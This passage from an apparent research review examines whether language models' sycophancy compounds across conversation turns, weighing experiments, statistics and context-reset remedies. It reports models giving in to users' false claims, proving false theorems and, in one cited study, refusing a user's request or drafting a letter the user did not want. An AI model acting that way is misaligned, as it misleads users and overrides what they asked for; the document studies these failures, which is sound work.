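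*TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) challenged three older models up to seven times on the same question. When the user gave critical feedback on its answers to hard multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 29.3% of the time after one follow-up, 6.0% after three and 5.1% after seven. Guessing among the ten options would score 10%. Claude Haiku did better, but in one condition its accuracy also fell, from 76.7% to 30.2%.

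Liu and colleagues describe this as sycophancy compounding over the conversation. Llama's losses slowed, however, from a net 55% of its remaining correct answers per follow-up between the first and third follow-ups to only about 4% per follow-up after that. One might expect losses to speed up if each concession made the next more likely, but the slowdown isn't good evidence against compounding. The answers that survive three challenges are probably the ones the model is most confident in, so they would be harder to change even if earlier concessions did have an effect.

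In FIGS, another language model plays the user and reacts to what the assistant says. Each conversation has five user messages and five replies. A judge model reads the whole conversation and quotes the sentence that most clearly shows each failure. With an ordinary system prompt, eight recent models failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 conversations that test sycophancy.

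| Reply containing the quoted sentence | Share of sycophancy failures |
|---|---|
| First | 6% |
| Second | 17% |
| Third | 20% |
| Fourth | 26% |
| Fifth | 31% |

Pulipaka and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy building over turns. Some of the rise comes from the study's design, because a model can't give way to pressure before the user has applied any, and the simulated user's plan supplies arguments and pressure for each turn. The judge also quotes the clearest failure rather than the earliest, so failures may begin earlier than the table shows, as the researchers acknowledge. One type of failure, a first judgement that already favours the user, needs no pressure, yet only 17% of the sentences quoted for it were in the first reply.

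More persistent pressure had little effect. The scenarios had three levels of severity, from trivial matters with a user who accepts correction to serious ones with a user who keeps pressing. The average failure rate was 46.5% at the lowest level and 48.6% at the highest. The stakes rose along with the pressure, though, and higher stakes may have made the models more careful.

A system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first cut the failure rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 64.4% to 7.4%, and reduced it in every other model. With either this prompt or the ordinary one, the judge never found a model that refused to update on good evidence. That looks better than the trade-off that Shapira and colleagues found, but the evidence in these scenarios may have been easy to accept. However, with the accuracy prompt, Gemini ignored or misrepresented what users had shared about their feelings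 and circumstances in 41.8% of the conversations designed to test this, up from 5.5% with the ordinary prompt.

### One turn compared with two

A more direct test gives the model the same false claim either in the first message or after it has answered. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) did this with 500 medical questions and five open-weight models, in 1.2 million trials. The models endorsed the claim in 2.53% of replies when it came with the question and in 6.99% when it came after they had answered. SycEval, which used some questions from the same source, had found more sycophancy when the claim came first.

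*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison using questions about images, such as clock faces and pathology slides, and found mixed results.

| Study | Model | Followed a claim made with the question | Followed a claim made after the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.2% | 2.7% |
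| | Mistral Small 24B | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| | Qwen2.5 72B | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| | DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 4.5% | 14.1% |
| Islam and colleagues | GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| | Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| | Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |

Results depended on the type of question as well as the model. Islam and colleagues also measured how often models gave in to the user in their written reasoning. When the claim came in a second turn, the average rate across models fell on three of the four sets of questions but rose from 63.6% to 71.1% on the fourth. That set consisted of yes-or-no questions about pathology images, where a user who rejects one answer leaves only the other.

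The choice of questions does not easily explain the medical result. Ping and colleagues kept a two-turn trial only if the first answer was correct, whereas the one-turn trials included questions the model might have got wrong anyway. This difference should have made the two-turn rate lower. However, the later claim also directly challenged the model's earlier answer, and Gemma's overreaction to an adviser who disagreed suggests that contradiction has its own effect. A second turn therefore adds both a visible answer, which can help a model hold its position, and a contradiction of that answer, which may work against it. Neither study separated these effects by hiding the first answer.

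When the false claim came with the question, citing several invented sources raised the medical models' sycophancy from 1.99% to 3.08%. When the claim came after the answer, similar citations lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67%. In the two models whose reasoning the researchers analysed, more of the reasoning went into checking the user's claim and evidence when the claim came after the answer. A model that has already dealt with the medical question may be better able to detect a suspect source.

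In their reasoning, these models also went back over their own earlier answers. Of the few two-turn trials where this took up more than 40% of the reasoning, about 77% ended in sycophancy, compared with under 2% of those with little re-examination. Re-examining an answer may lead a model to abandon it. But as Ping and colleagues recognise, the causation may run the other way, since a model that is about to change its answer has to say something about the one it is giving up.

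Islam and colleagues took cases in which a model had given sycophantic answers under every kind of pressure they tried, and replaced its reasoning with what it had written when there was no pressure. The user's false claim stayed in the input, and the model then produced only the final answer. This corrected 79.2% of the sycophantic answers on mathematical problems, but only 31.4% on the pathology questions. Text that a model has already written can thus counteract a user's claim, especially when, unlike an unexplained "yes", it contains the working that leads to the answer.

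### Why agreement can rise without self-conditioning

Suppose a user challenges a correct answer five times, and each challenge has a 20% chance of making the model give in, regardless of what happened before. The chance that it has given in at least once is 20% after one challenge, 49% after three and 67% after five, only because there have been more attempts. If the model also tends to keep its latest answer, accuracy will decline steadily, much as it does in TRUTH DECAY.

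Users may also bring new arguments. Suppose a model gives a user's claim a 10% chance of being true, and the user then offers three independent arguments, each twice as likely to be available if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds rise from 1/9 to 8/9, so the model should now give the claim a 47% chance. A large shift towards the user can therefore be warranted, even if the claim is false. Liu and colleagues included a version in which another model wrote persuasive arguments for a wrong answer, and the users in FIGS bring arguments too. The word-for-word repetition in SYCON Bench avoids confusing warranted updates with sycophancy, because hearing the same sentence a fifth time adds almost no information.

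The conversation also gets longer, which can affect a model whatever the text is about. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations with GPT-4.1 Mini from 38 students. Each student made 90 queries on average, and the conversations averaged about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then gave five models a student's history and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts from Reddit in which the forum's readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not at least suggest this. For comparison, they replaced the student's history with unrelated conversations of the same length generated by ChatGPT.

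Including a student's real history in the input raised sycophancy by 25 percentage points in Llama 4 Scout and 12 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The unrelated conversations raised it by 15 and 9 points, so more than half of the increase in these models appeared without any information about the user. The Llama figures are less reliable because the model produced nonsense with many of the long histories, and the researchers had to exclude them. Real histories raised sycophancy by only 4 points in GPT-4.1 Mini and 2 in Claude Sonnet 4, and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

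This comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because the unrelated conversations also contained assistant replies, and a model might have become more agreeable by imitating them. It is also a poor test of self-conditioning, because GPT-4.1 Mini wrote all the replies in the students' histories. The other four models were given another model's replies under the assistant label. GPT-4.1 Mini, the only model given its own replies, was among the least affected.

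A long history can also reveal what the user thinks. Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain political topics and had the students rate how well the explanations matched their own views. The match improved only when the model could correctly infer those views from the history. For three of the five models, a short stored profile of the student increased sycophancy in the advice far more than the full history did. This again suggests that information about the user can matter more than the length of the input.

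Finally, some questions are simply easier to dislodge a model from. Suppose a user challenges each answer twice. On half of the questions the model gives way 80% of the time, on the other half 10% of the time, and the first challenge has no effect on the second. The model gives way to the first challenge in 45% of cases, and most of those are the easy questions:

0.5 × 0.8 / 0.45 = 89%.

After giving way once, the model gives way to the second challenge with probability 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.1 = 72%. If it held firm the first time, the probability is 23%. In the transcripts, the model would appear about three times as likely to give way if it had already done so, even though its first response has no effect on its second.

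Real questions differ widely in how often they produce sycophancy. In the two-turn medical trials, a question one standard deviation more prone to sycophancy than average had about 16 times the odds of producing it. A model one standard deviation more prone than average had 5.6 times the odds. Over all the trials, the rate was 16.6% for questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk, and between 1.8% and 5.5% for the other categories. Comparing different conversations cannot remove these differences, so experiments that change only the assistant's earlier turns are especially useful.

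### How agreement changes the user

An early agreement may also lead to later ones through its effect on the user. A user who is told "yes, that breaks even" may become more confident and stop saying "I think". The user then states the claim more firmly, and the model may agree because of the firmer wording. This could happen even if the model gave no weight to its own earlier "yes".

Batista and Griffiths analysed the user's half of the loop. They imagine a user who updates beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule but doesn't realise that the chatbot chooses its examples to fit whatever the user has just proposed. Let h be a hypothesis, d₀ what the user has already seen and d₁ the chatbot's next example. The user states a hypothesis h* with probability p(h* | d₀), and the chatbot draws its example from p(d₁ | h*). Averaged over the hypotheses that the user might state, the probability of an example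 is

Σ p(d₁ | h*) × p(h* | d₀) = p(d₁ | d₀),

which is exactly how likely the user already thought that example was. On average, then, the example leaves the user's belief where it started:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

Individual users can still become much more confident. If 100 people each consider hypothesis A 60% likely and B 40% likely, about 60 of them will propose A and 40 will propose B. The chatbot then keeps giving each person examples that fit their proposal, until about 60 people are nearly certain of A and 40 are nearly certain of B. The average belief in A is still about 60%, so the group as a whole has learned nothing.

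Batista and Griffiths tested this by asking 557 people to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people think of a narrower one, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis and how sure they were of it, and a chatbot showed them another sequence.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
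|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% |
| With instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% |

Ordinary GPT-5.1 also raised people's confidence about as much as the explicitly sycophantic versions did. A chatbot can mislead in this way without saying anything false, since 8-10-12 does fit the rule. But the evidence against confirming sequences is weaker than the top and bottom rows suggest. They did not differ significantly from contradicting sequences, and it is unclear why random sequences worked so much better than ones chosen to prove people wrong.

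This covers only half of the loop, because nobody in the experiment went back to the chatbot with a bolder claim to see whether it agreed more readily. The image study gives some idea of what would happen. When the false claim came with the question, the models adopted it 57.9% of the time if the user stated it flatly, 30.2% if the user presented it as a belief, and 24.0% if the user expressed strong conviction. When Islam and colleagues reworded the messages, the models still adopted the flat statement most often, but the results for belief and conviction became hard to tell apart. So a user might well get more agreement by dropping "I think", but might not by adding "I'm absolutely certain".

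FIGS also shows how much a conversation can depend on the simulated user's reactions. Pulipaka and colleagues ran 200 of their scenarios three times with each of three assistants and had another model compare pairs of transcripts. Only 2% of the pairs were essentially the same conversation. The comparison model attributed 69% of the differences to the simulated user, 21% to the assistant and the rest to both. In 38% of the pairs that tested sycophancy, the assistant's behaviour differed in a way that mattered for the test. For example, it held its position in one run and abandoned it in the other.

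An experiment on self-conditioning has to keep the user's messages fixed, because otherwise a change in the assistant's first reply would also change what the user says next. Fixed messages leave out the user's reaction to that reply, so the experiment may correctly measure how a model responds to its own words but still underestimate how much an early agreement matters in a conversation with a real person.

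## Whether agreeing once makes the next agreement more likely

To show that an early agreement causes later ones, an experimenter has to change the assistant's earlier reply and keep the user's messages the same. Much of the evidence cited for compounding comes from studies that did not do this. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) warns that persistent agreement can stop a long conversation from recovering, but the finding it cites is from *SycEval*, in which Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues kept pressuring the models throughout.

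More recently, several groups have rewritten the assistant's turns and measured the effect on later responses. Most of them planted a wrong answer that no user had proposed, so their results are better evidence about self-conditioning than about agreement.

### The same wrong answer from the user or the assistant

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues put a wrong answer either in the user's message or in the assistant's earlier replies. They gave three commercial models 43 problems about how common shapes intersect and are oriented. In the user version, the question ended with "I think the correct answer is" and a wrong number. In the assistant version, the user asked the question twice, the assistant replied with the wrong number both times, and the user then asked a third time.

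| Model | Correct with no wrong answer shown | Correct after the user's wrong answer | Correct after the assistant's wrong answer, given twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 17.9% | 16.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 68.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 41.3% | 38.1% |

On average, accuracy fell by 39% in the user version and 37% in the assistant version, or about 22 and 20 percentage points. The percentages are relative, so GPT-4.1's drop from 45.6% to 17.9% counts as 61%.

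The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. Sonnet dropped 16 points after the user's suggestion but only 5 after the replies that appeared to be its own. GPT-4.1 and Gemini dropped slightly more after the assistant's replies, but that version contained the wrong answer twice and the other contained it once. These results don't suggest that models generally give more weight to their own earlier answers than to the user's.

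Gemini lost about 40% of its accuracy in both versions, even with thinking switched on and limited to 2,048 tokens. The Qwen3 thinking models were unaffected by wrong histories when adding up running totals, so thinking does not protect every model on every task. Gemini's token limit may have been too low, or thinking may help mainly when the model can easily work out the answer again.

The researchers inserted these wrong answers into the conversation themselves, usually choosing the mistake that the model most often made on that problem, or a random number if it never made one. A model might be unusually likely to accept its own typical mistake. On the other hand, a user who asks the same question three times sounds dissatisfied, which might have prompted the models to reconsider their answer.

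The researchers ran a similar test with programming problems. A wrong program from the user lowered the success rate by 45% on average, and five earlier assistant turns containing a wrong program lowered it by 36%. They chose 50 problems that each model had failed on its first try, so a wrong suggestion probably does less damage in ordinary programming, where the models more often succeed on their own.

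The models also copied correct programs, so an earlier reply can steer a model even when it contains no mistakes. One problem asks whether three cards marked a, b and c can be put in order with at most one swap. The researchers supplied a solution that lists the answer for all six possible arrangements, and Claude used this approach in all 50 of its attempts, whether the solution came from the user or the assistant. Across five such problems, the three models adopted the supplied approach in 55% of attempts when it came from the user and 41% when it came from the assistant, compared with 5% when they had not seen it. (The paper gives the first two figures as 28% and 20%, but these seem to be counts out of 50 attempts.)

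### One mistake or five

Nam and colleagues tested whether repetition matters, using three small open-weight models and six sets of multiple-choice questions. They picked a wrong option at random and had the assistant give it one to five times.

| Model | No mistake | Assistant, once | Assistant, twice | Assistant, three times | Assistant, five times | User, once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.0% | 48.1% | 44.5% | 41.4% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
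| Gemma 2 2B | 41.2% | 24.2% | 21.8% | 18.8% | 15.7% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.0% | 58.8% | 55.4% | 52.3% | 49.3% | 50.0% |

Accuracy fell with each increase in the number of mistakes. The first mistake caused the largest drop, 40% to 67% of the drop that five produced, and there is no sign of a threshold.

The last column compares the user and the assistant more fairly, because each gives the wrong answer once. In all three models, the user's mistake did more harm than the assistant's. Qwen2.5 even did worse after one mistake from the user than after five from the assistant. This seems to conflict with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in an answer when it is labeled as the assistant's, but the user in their study, unlike the user here, never claimed to believe the answer.

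Earlier mistakes also seem to do less harm when the model can easily answer the question itself. Five mistakes barely affected Qwen3 4B on school science questions, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.2%. On graduate-level science questions it fell from 40.9% to 15.2%, worse than guessing among four options. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model's initial competence is only weakly related to how it does after seeing a mistake. That is true of GPT-4.1 on the spatial problems, but for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy on a problem before and after seeing a mistake was fairly strongly correlated (0.52 to 0.74).

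A model would do worse with each repetition if it treated every one as independent evidence. It would also do worse if it were only continuing a pattern, because an assistant that has answered a question the same way five times in a conversation will probably do so a sixth time.

Pattern continuation explains another of their results better. The researchers took questions with no single right answer, showed a model one of its own earlier replies several times, and asked again. Gemini 2.5 Pro normally wrote about 49 different replies in 50 attempts at a question from PRISM, a collection of real users' prompts. After seeing the same reply five times, it wrote 8 different ones on average. In multiple-choice tests of seven open-weight models, repeating a correct answer reduced the variety of answers about as much as repeating a wrong one.

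All of this concerns repeating an answer to the same question. In the running-sum experiment, by contrast, the wrong totals made the model worse at the next addition, which was a new problem.

### Changing sides

The result that most resembles sycophancy towards oneself comes from a test of opinions. Nam and colleagues took 56 debatable claims, such as that employers should be allowed to monitor their staff, and had the same three commercial models answer yes or no with a single letter. By default, the models gave their less common answer 2% to 4% of the time. When the assistant's two earlier turns took the side opposite their usual answer, the models switched to that side in 28% of replies on average. When the user instead stated the opposite view with "I strongly believe", they switched in 18%.

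| Model | Opposite view given by the user | Opposite view given by the assistant, twice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19.6% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.6% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0% | 22.9% |

The gap is large for Sonnet and Gemini, but the assistant's view again appeared twice and the user's once. The assistant's turns also contained the exact letter the model had to produce next, which makes copying easy. Having the user give the view twice would show how much of the difference comes from repetition.

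Nam and colleagues describe the models as even more sycophantic towards their supposed earlier replies than towards the user. But the user never expresses an opinion in the assistant version, so it doesn't involve sycophancy as defined so far. Consistency or copying would explain the result equally well.

Their experiments also never combine the two sources. In a real agreement error, the user makes a false claim and the assistant endorses it, and we want to know how much the endorsement adds. We can't work that out from the separate falls. If the user's claim has already persuaded the model, the assistant's endorsement may change nothing. The endorsement might instead have more effect than it would alone, because it seems to confirm the user's claim.

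### Proving a theorem the model supposedly wrote

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) did test a later task that depends on an earlier false statement. Its benchmark contains 501 problems based on mathematics competitions from 2025. A language model altered the problems to ask for a proof of something false, and a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad checked and refined them. One original problem asks for the radius of the circle through the corners of a certain hexagon. The radius is about 3.28, and the altered version asks for a proof that it is less than 3.

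A reply counts as sycophantic if the model tries to prove the false statement without noticing the problem. In the ordinary condition, where the user just asks for a proof, GPT-5 did this least often, in 28.5% of cases, and DeepSeek V3.1 most often, in 70.1%. These replies may not all be agreement errors. On the proof problems, GPT-5's rate was 20.8% when it could solve the original version and 47.2% when it could not, so it may sometimes have been unable to tell that the statement was false. The researchers note that even the small Qwen3-4B can usually disprove the false statements when asked to. But asking for a disproof reveals that the statement is false, so it is not a neutral question.

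In the "self-sycophancy" test, the conversation has three turns:

1. The user asks the model for an interesting and challenging theorem.
2. The researchers discard the model's reply and put one of the false theorems in its place.
3. The user asks for a full proof.

The rate of sycophantic replies rose by up to 15.6 percentage points over the ordinary condition, depending on the model. Petrov and colleagues do not report a significance test for these rises. With about 500 problems, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way, so the difference between two such rates would have a margin of about 6 points if the runs were independent. A rise of 15.6 points is well beyond that, but some of the smaller rises could be due to chance.

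Even the largest rise might not come from the model treating the theorem as its own, because the instructions changed too. The ordinary prompt told the model to say clearly if it was unsure of a step, and added that admitting uncertainty was much better than making incorrect statements. In the three-turn version, the user only asked for a full proof with each step carefully explained. Instructions can have a large effect on this benchmark, since DeepSeek V3.1's rate fell by 34.1 points when the researchers told it to check whether the statement was provable.

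The conditions also differ in that the user introduces the false statement in the ordinary version, while the assistant introduces it in the three-turn version and has no user claim to agree with. The test therefore compares how much the model relies on the user's statements with how much it relies on its own, much as Nam and colleagues did, and again omits the case where the user and the model say the same thing. A useful control would keep the three turns and the wording but attribute the theorem to another model.

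A model can abandon a proof of a false statement after writing it. When Petrov and colleagues had Qwen3-4B repeatedly check and revise its own proofs, its sycophancy rate dropped by 12.5 points to 43.1%. Having it write four proofs and choose the best lowered the rate by only 5.4 points, because the model often chose a proof of the false statement over a reply that pointed out the error.

### Taking over a conversation that has gone wrong

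This question matters to developers because a user may return to an old conversation after the company has replaced the model. In December 2025, Anthropic described a test in which a new Claude model continues real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button. Some of these users were struggling with their mental health, and the older models had sometimes responded badly. Anthropic says the new model reads the old replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change direction.

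Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4.5 continue conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. It changed course appropriately in only 10% of them. Yet in conversations that an automated tester started from scratch, the Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. A model can apparently become much less sycophantic in new conversations and still often fail to correct course when it continues a sycophantic one.

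In 2026, Anthropic used the same method to test Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on conversations about personal guidance. It again explained that the test is harder because the new model tends to stay consistent.

This is the most realistic evidence available, because the agreements happened in conversations with real users. But it is hard to interpret, because Anthropic chose conversations in which an earlier model had been sycophantic. They probably contain unusually persuasive or persistent users, or questions on which models tend to give in. A new model might be just as sycophantic with the old replies deleted. The explanation about consistency may well be right, but testing it would require rerunning each conversation with the sycophantic replies removed or replaced by better ones, and comparing the results.

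An older model wrote the replies in this test. As with the injected histories, if models recognise their own style, the new model might treat these replies differently from ones it wrote itself.

### When consistency leads to disagreement

If models tend to stay consistent with the conversation so far, they should sometimes resist a user who changes direction. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public accounts of this. In one, a user asked an assistant for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant refused, listing the pictures the user had already asked for that day and pointing out that several earlier attempts had also been "final". People are more likely to post about strange behaviour than ordinary behaviour, so such accounts can't show how common this resistance is.

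Yang then gave six models controlled conversation histories followed by an instruction that conflicted with them. The models generally held on to positions based on the history. Some resisted the task, while others produced a document that didn't do what the user had asked for. In an experiment with 360 people, one version of the assistant wrote a letter that asked only for a suspension instead of a cancellation. Three quarters of the participants who received this letter sent it, including 11 who said at the end that they wanted to cancel.

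Yang treats this as the reverse of sycophancy, since the model gives too much weight to the history and too little to what the user says now. A tendency to stay consistent with earlier answers could produce either behavior. After saying "yes, that breaks even", a model with this tendency will keep agreeing for as long as the user believes the claim. If the user then says, correctly, that the investment loses 1% per cycle, that model should defend its earlier answer, while a model that only follows the user's opinion should change its answer immediately. Researchers cannot distinguish these two models with an experiment in which the user always pushes in the same direction.

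### An experiment that would isolate the effect

The investment example can be turned into a suitable test. The user begins by stating that an investment that loses 10% and then gains 10% breaks even, and asks for help with a short note about it. The experimenter then inserts one of three replies of similar length:

- The assistant agrees that the investment breaks even.
- The assistant says that it does not break even.
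- The assistant offers to help with the note and says nothing about the claim.

In every version, the user then sends the same message, asking what $100,000 becomes after six cycles. The experimenter counts how often the model answers $100,000 instead of about $94,148. The test should include only models that reject the claim when asked neutrally in a fresh conversation, so that the planted "yes" is an agreement error.

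The most important comparison is between conversations where the assistant agreed with the user's claim and conversations where its reply said nothing relevant to the claim. Both contain the claim, so any difference in later agreement must come from the assistant's reply. Comparing agreement only with disagreement would not be enough, because a large gap might mean that disagreeing makes later agreement less likely and that agreeing has no effect.

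To test whether ownership matters, the experimenter repeats all three versions with a note saying that a different model wrote the first reply, as Kumaran and colleagues did with their city questions. The reply's wording and position stay the same. The original versions need a matching note saying that the model wrote the reply itself, in case adding any note changes the answer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model answers $100,000 in 30% of conversations when the first reply is irrelevant, whichever note that reply carries. It gives the same answer in 45% of conversations after its own "yes" and in 40% after another model's "yes". The model's own early agreement then adds 15 percentage points to the error rate. Of these, 10 would have appeared whoever had agreed, and the other 5 come from ownership.

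An effect of 5 points is hard to detect, because it is a difference between two differences and so contains the random error of four separate rates. If *n* is the number of conversations in each version, the standard error is

√[(0.45 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70)/*n*] = √(0.9075/*n*).

For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, it has to be about 2.8 standard errors in size. That gives

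*n* = 0.9075 × (2.8/0.05)² ≈ 2,850

conversations per version. They should cover many different false claims, because 50 attempts at the same question tell us much less than 50 questions do. Using the same claims in every version would reduce the number needed. The overall effect of 15 points would be far easier to detect, and a few hundred conversations per version would be plenty.

The model still didn't write an inserted "yes", and with many newer models the insertion would lack the hidden reasoning that a real reply leaves behind. If a model sometimes agrees with a claim and sometimes doesn't, the experimenter can avoid both problems by sampling many replies to the same first message, keeping some of each kind, and continuing from them with the same second message. Because the input is identical, only chance decides which reply the model gives, so the comparison is as fair as if the experimenter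 had assigned the replies. But this only works for claims that get both kinds of reply, and those may be the claims where an earlier answer has the most influence.

The second message determines what kind of compounding the experiment can detect. The question about six cycles tests whether the model carries the original mistake forward. An unrelated false claim, perhaps about tax, would test whether the model has become more agreeable in general. Another version should begin with a true claim and a justified "yes", to check whether correct agreements have the same effect. The user could also correct the original claim, which would distinguish consistency with the earlier answer from deference to the user.

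### What existing studies cover

Existing studies cover parts of this design.

| Assistant's earlier turn | User's next message | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|
| States something false that the user has not claimed | The same question again | Nam and colleagues; Huang and Zhang |
| States something false that the user has not claimed | A task that assumes it is true | Petrov and colleagues |
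| Gives an answer, attributed to the model itself or to another model | Advice from another model on the same question | Kumaran and colleagues |
| Gives the correct answer | A false claim about the same question | Shapira and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Agrees with a real user | The rest of the conversation | Anthropic, with no neutral version |
| Agrees, disagrees or says nothing relevant, after the same false claim | A question that depends on the claim | None of these studies |
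| Agrees, disagrees or says nothing relevant, after the same false claim | An unrelated false claim | None of these studies |

The studies in the fourth row come closest to showing what happens when the assistant first answers correctly. The three open-weight models whose attention heads Chen and colleagues traced were sycophantic more often when the user disputed a correct first answer than when the wrong opinion came with the question. Any protection from having answered correctly was therefore too weak to outweigh the effect of being contradicted. But the assistant didn't begin by agreeing with a false claim in either condition, so the comparison can't show whether an initial agreement would have made the models even more sycophantic.

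The first two rows give reasonable grounds for expecting that a model will often carry a mistake forward after agreeing with it. A planted wrong answer lowers accuracy on the same question even when no user has endorsed it, and at least some models will build a proof on a false theorem. It is still unknown how much the model's agreement adds to the effect of a claim the user has already made. The added effect could be small, because the user's claim alone did more damage than a single assistant reply in all three models where Nam and colleagues compared the two on equal terms. The closest evidence that one agreement makes a model more likely to accept the user's next, unrelated claim is still the running-sum experiment, which didn't involve agreement.

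## Removing, summarising and storing the conversation

If a model's earlier replies can lead it into further mistakes, one remedy is to stop showing it those replies. A context reset continues a task without some or all of the earlier conversation. Developers can build resets into their software, and users can get much the same effect by opening a new chat. Dropping old turns helped in the running-sum task, but there the model needed only the last total and the next word. An agreement error is harder to remove because the false claim also appears in the user's messages.

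### What each method leaves in the input

Suppose that in the investment example, the assistant agrees that the investment breaks even. It and the user then spend several turns on the layout of a note for clients before the user asks the question about six cycles.

| Method | What the model still sees of the first exchange | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | The percentages, the false claim and the assistant's "yes" | The model may answer $100,000 |
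| Fresh start with only the latest message | Nothing | The model has to guess or ask what a cycle is |
| Last exchange only | Nothing, because the last exchange was about layout | The same problem as with a fresh start |
| User's messages only | The percentages and the false claim | The user's claim can still mislead the model |
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | The percentages, the false claim and perhaps "The assistant confirmed that the investment breaks even" | The summary may have as much influence as the original "yes" |
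| User's requirements restated in one prompt | Whatever the writer of the new prompt includes | It depends on whether the prompt repeats the false claim |

Restating the requirements works well if the new prompt gives the percentages and leaves out the conclusion, because it then contains no false claim to mislead the model. But a user who believes the investment breaks even has no reason to leave out that conclusion.

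### When requirements arrive piece by piece

The best-known evidence for starting again comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 tasks, such as writing a program or solving a maths problem, that each stated every requirement in one message. They split each task into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will take until the boy is ready for the snowball fight. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say three hours, but the right answer is five.

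Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39% when the models received a task in pieces rather than all at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for writing commands to other software fell from 97.8% to 36.3%. Scores fell by only about 5% when all the pieces were given in one list, so splitting the task had lost little information. Results also became much less consistent, with scores differing by about 50 points between a good run and a bad run of the same task (the 90th and 10th percentiles). The two thinking models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

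Laban and colleagues blame this partly on premature answers. On the programming and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the final fifth. This is only a correlation, and certain kinds of problem may prompt early answers. But later answers seemed to contain leftovers from earlier ones. Even the correct programs that models eventually wrote were 27% longer than correct programs written from a single message.

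The researchers also tried repeating the user's requirements, without removing anything.

| How the user gave the requirements | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All in one list | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

The final message in the last row contained every requirement, as did the single list in the first row, but the scores were 18 and 14 points lower. They were lower even though the restated version had an advantage: a run counted as a success if the model had answered correctly at any earlier turn. Something in the earlier conversation must have lowered the scores. The models' own premature answers are the obvious candidate, but the input also still contained the user's scattered messages, and this comparison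 doesn't separate the two effects.

Researchers do not fully agree on the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models lose their way because they misjudge what the user wants, not because they lack the ability to do the task. That may explain the early wrong answers, but it explains less well why models still did poorly after a message that spelled out everything the user wanted.

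Newer models still have this problem. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that frontier models did worse when a user clarified, rejected or revised requests over several turns than on matched single-turn versions. The losses can be fairly small, though. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. That benchmark uses a different method, so its figures don't show how much models have improved since 2025.

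Laban and colleagues advise users whose chat is going badly to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and to start a new chat with the result. This is good advice for the snowball problem, where everything the user says is true. In the investment example, however, the consolidated prompt would carry the false claim into the new chat.

### Resetting when uncertainty jumps

A system that resets after every message wastes computation and may lose details, so Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, proposed resetting only when the model suddenly becomes less certain. They measured uncertainty by entropy,

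H = −Σ P(v) log P(v),

where the sum runs over every token v that could come next. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 if it is torn between two equally likely ones. The system averages this over all the tokens in a reply. If the average rises by more than a set amount from one reply to the next, the model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single prompt. A fresh copy of the model answers that prompt, and the conversation continues from there without any of the old replies.

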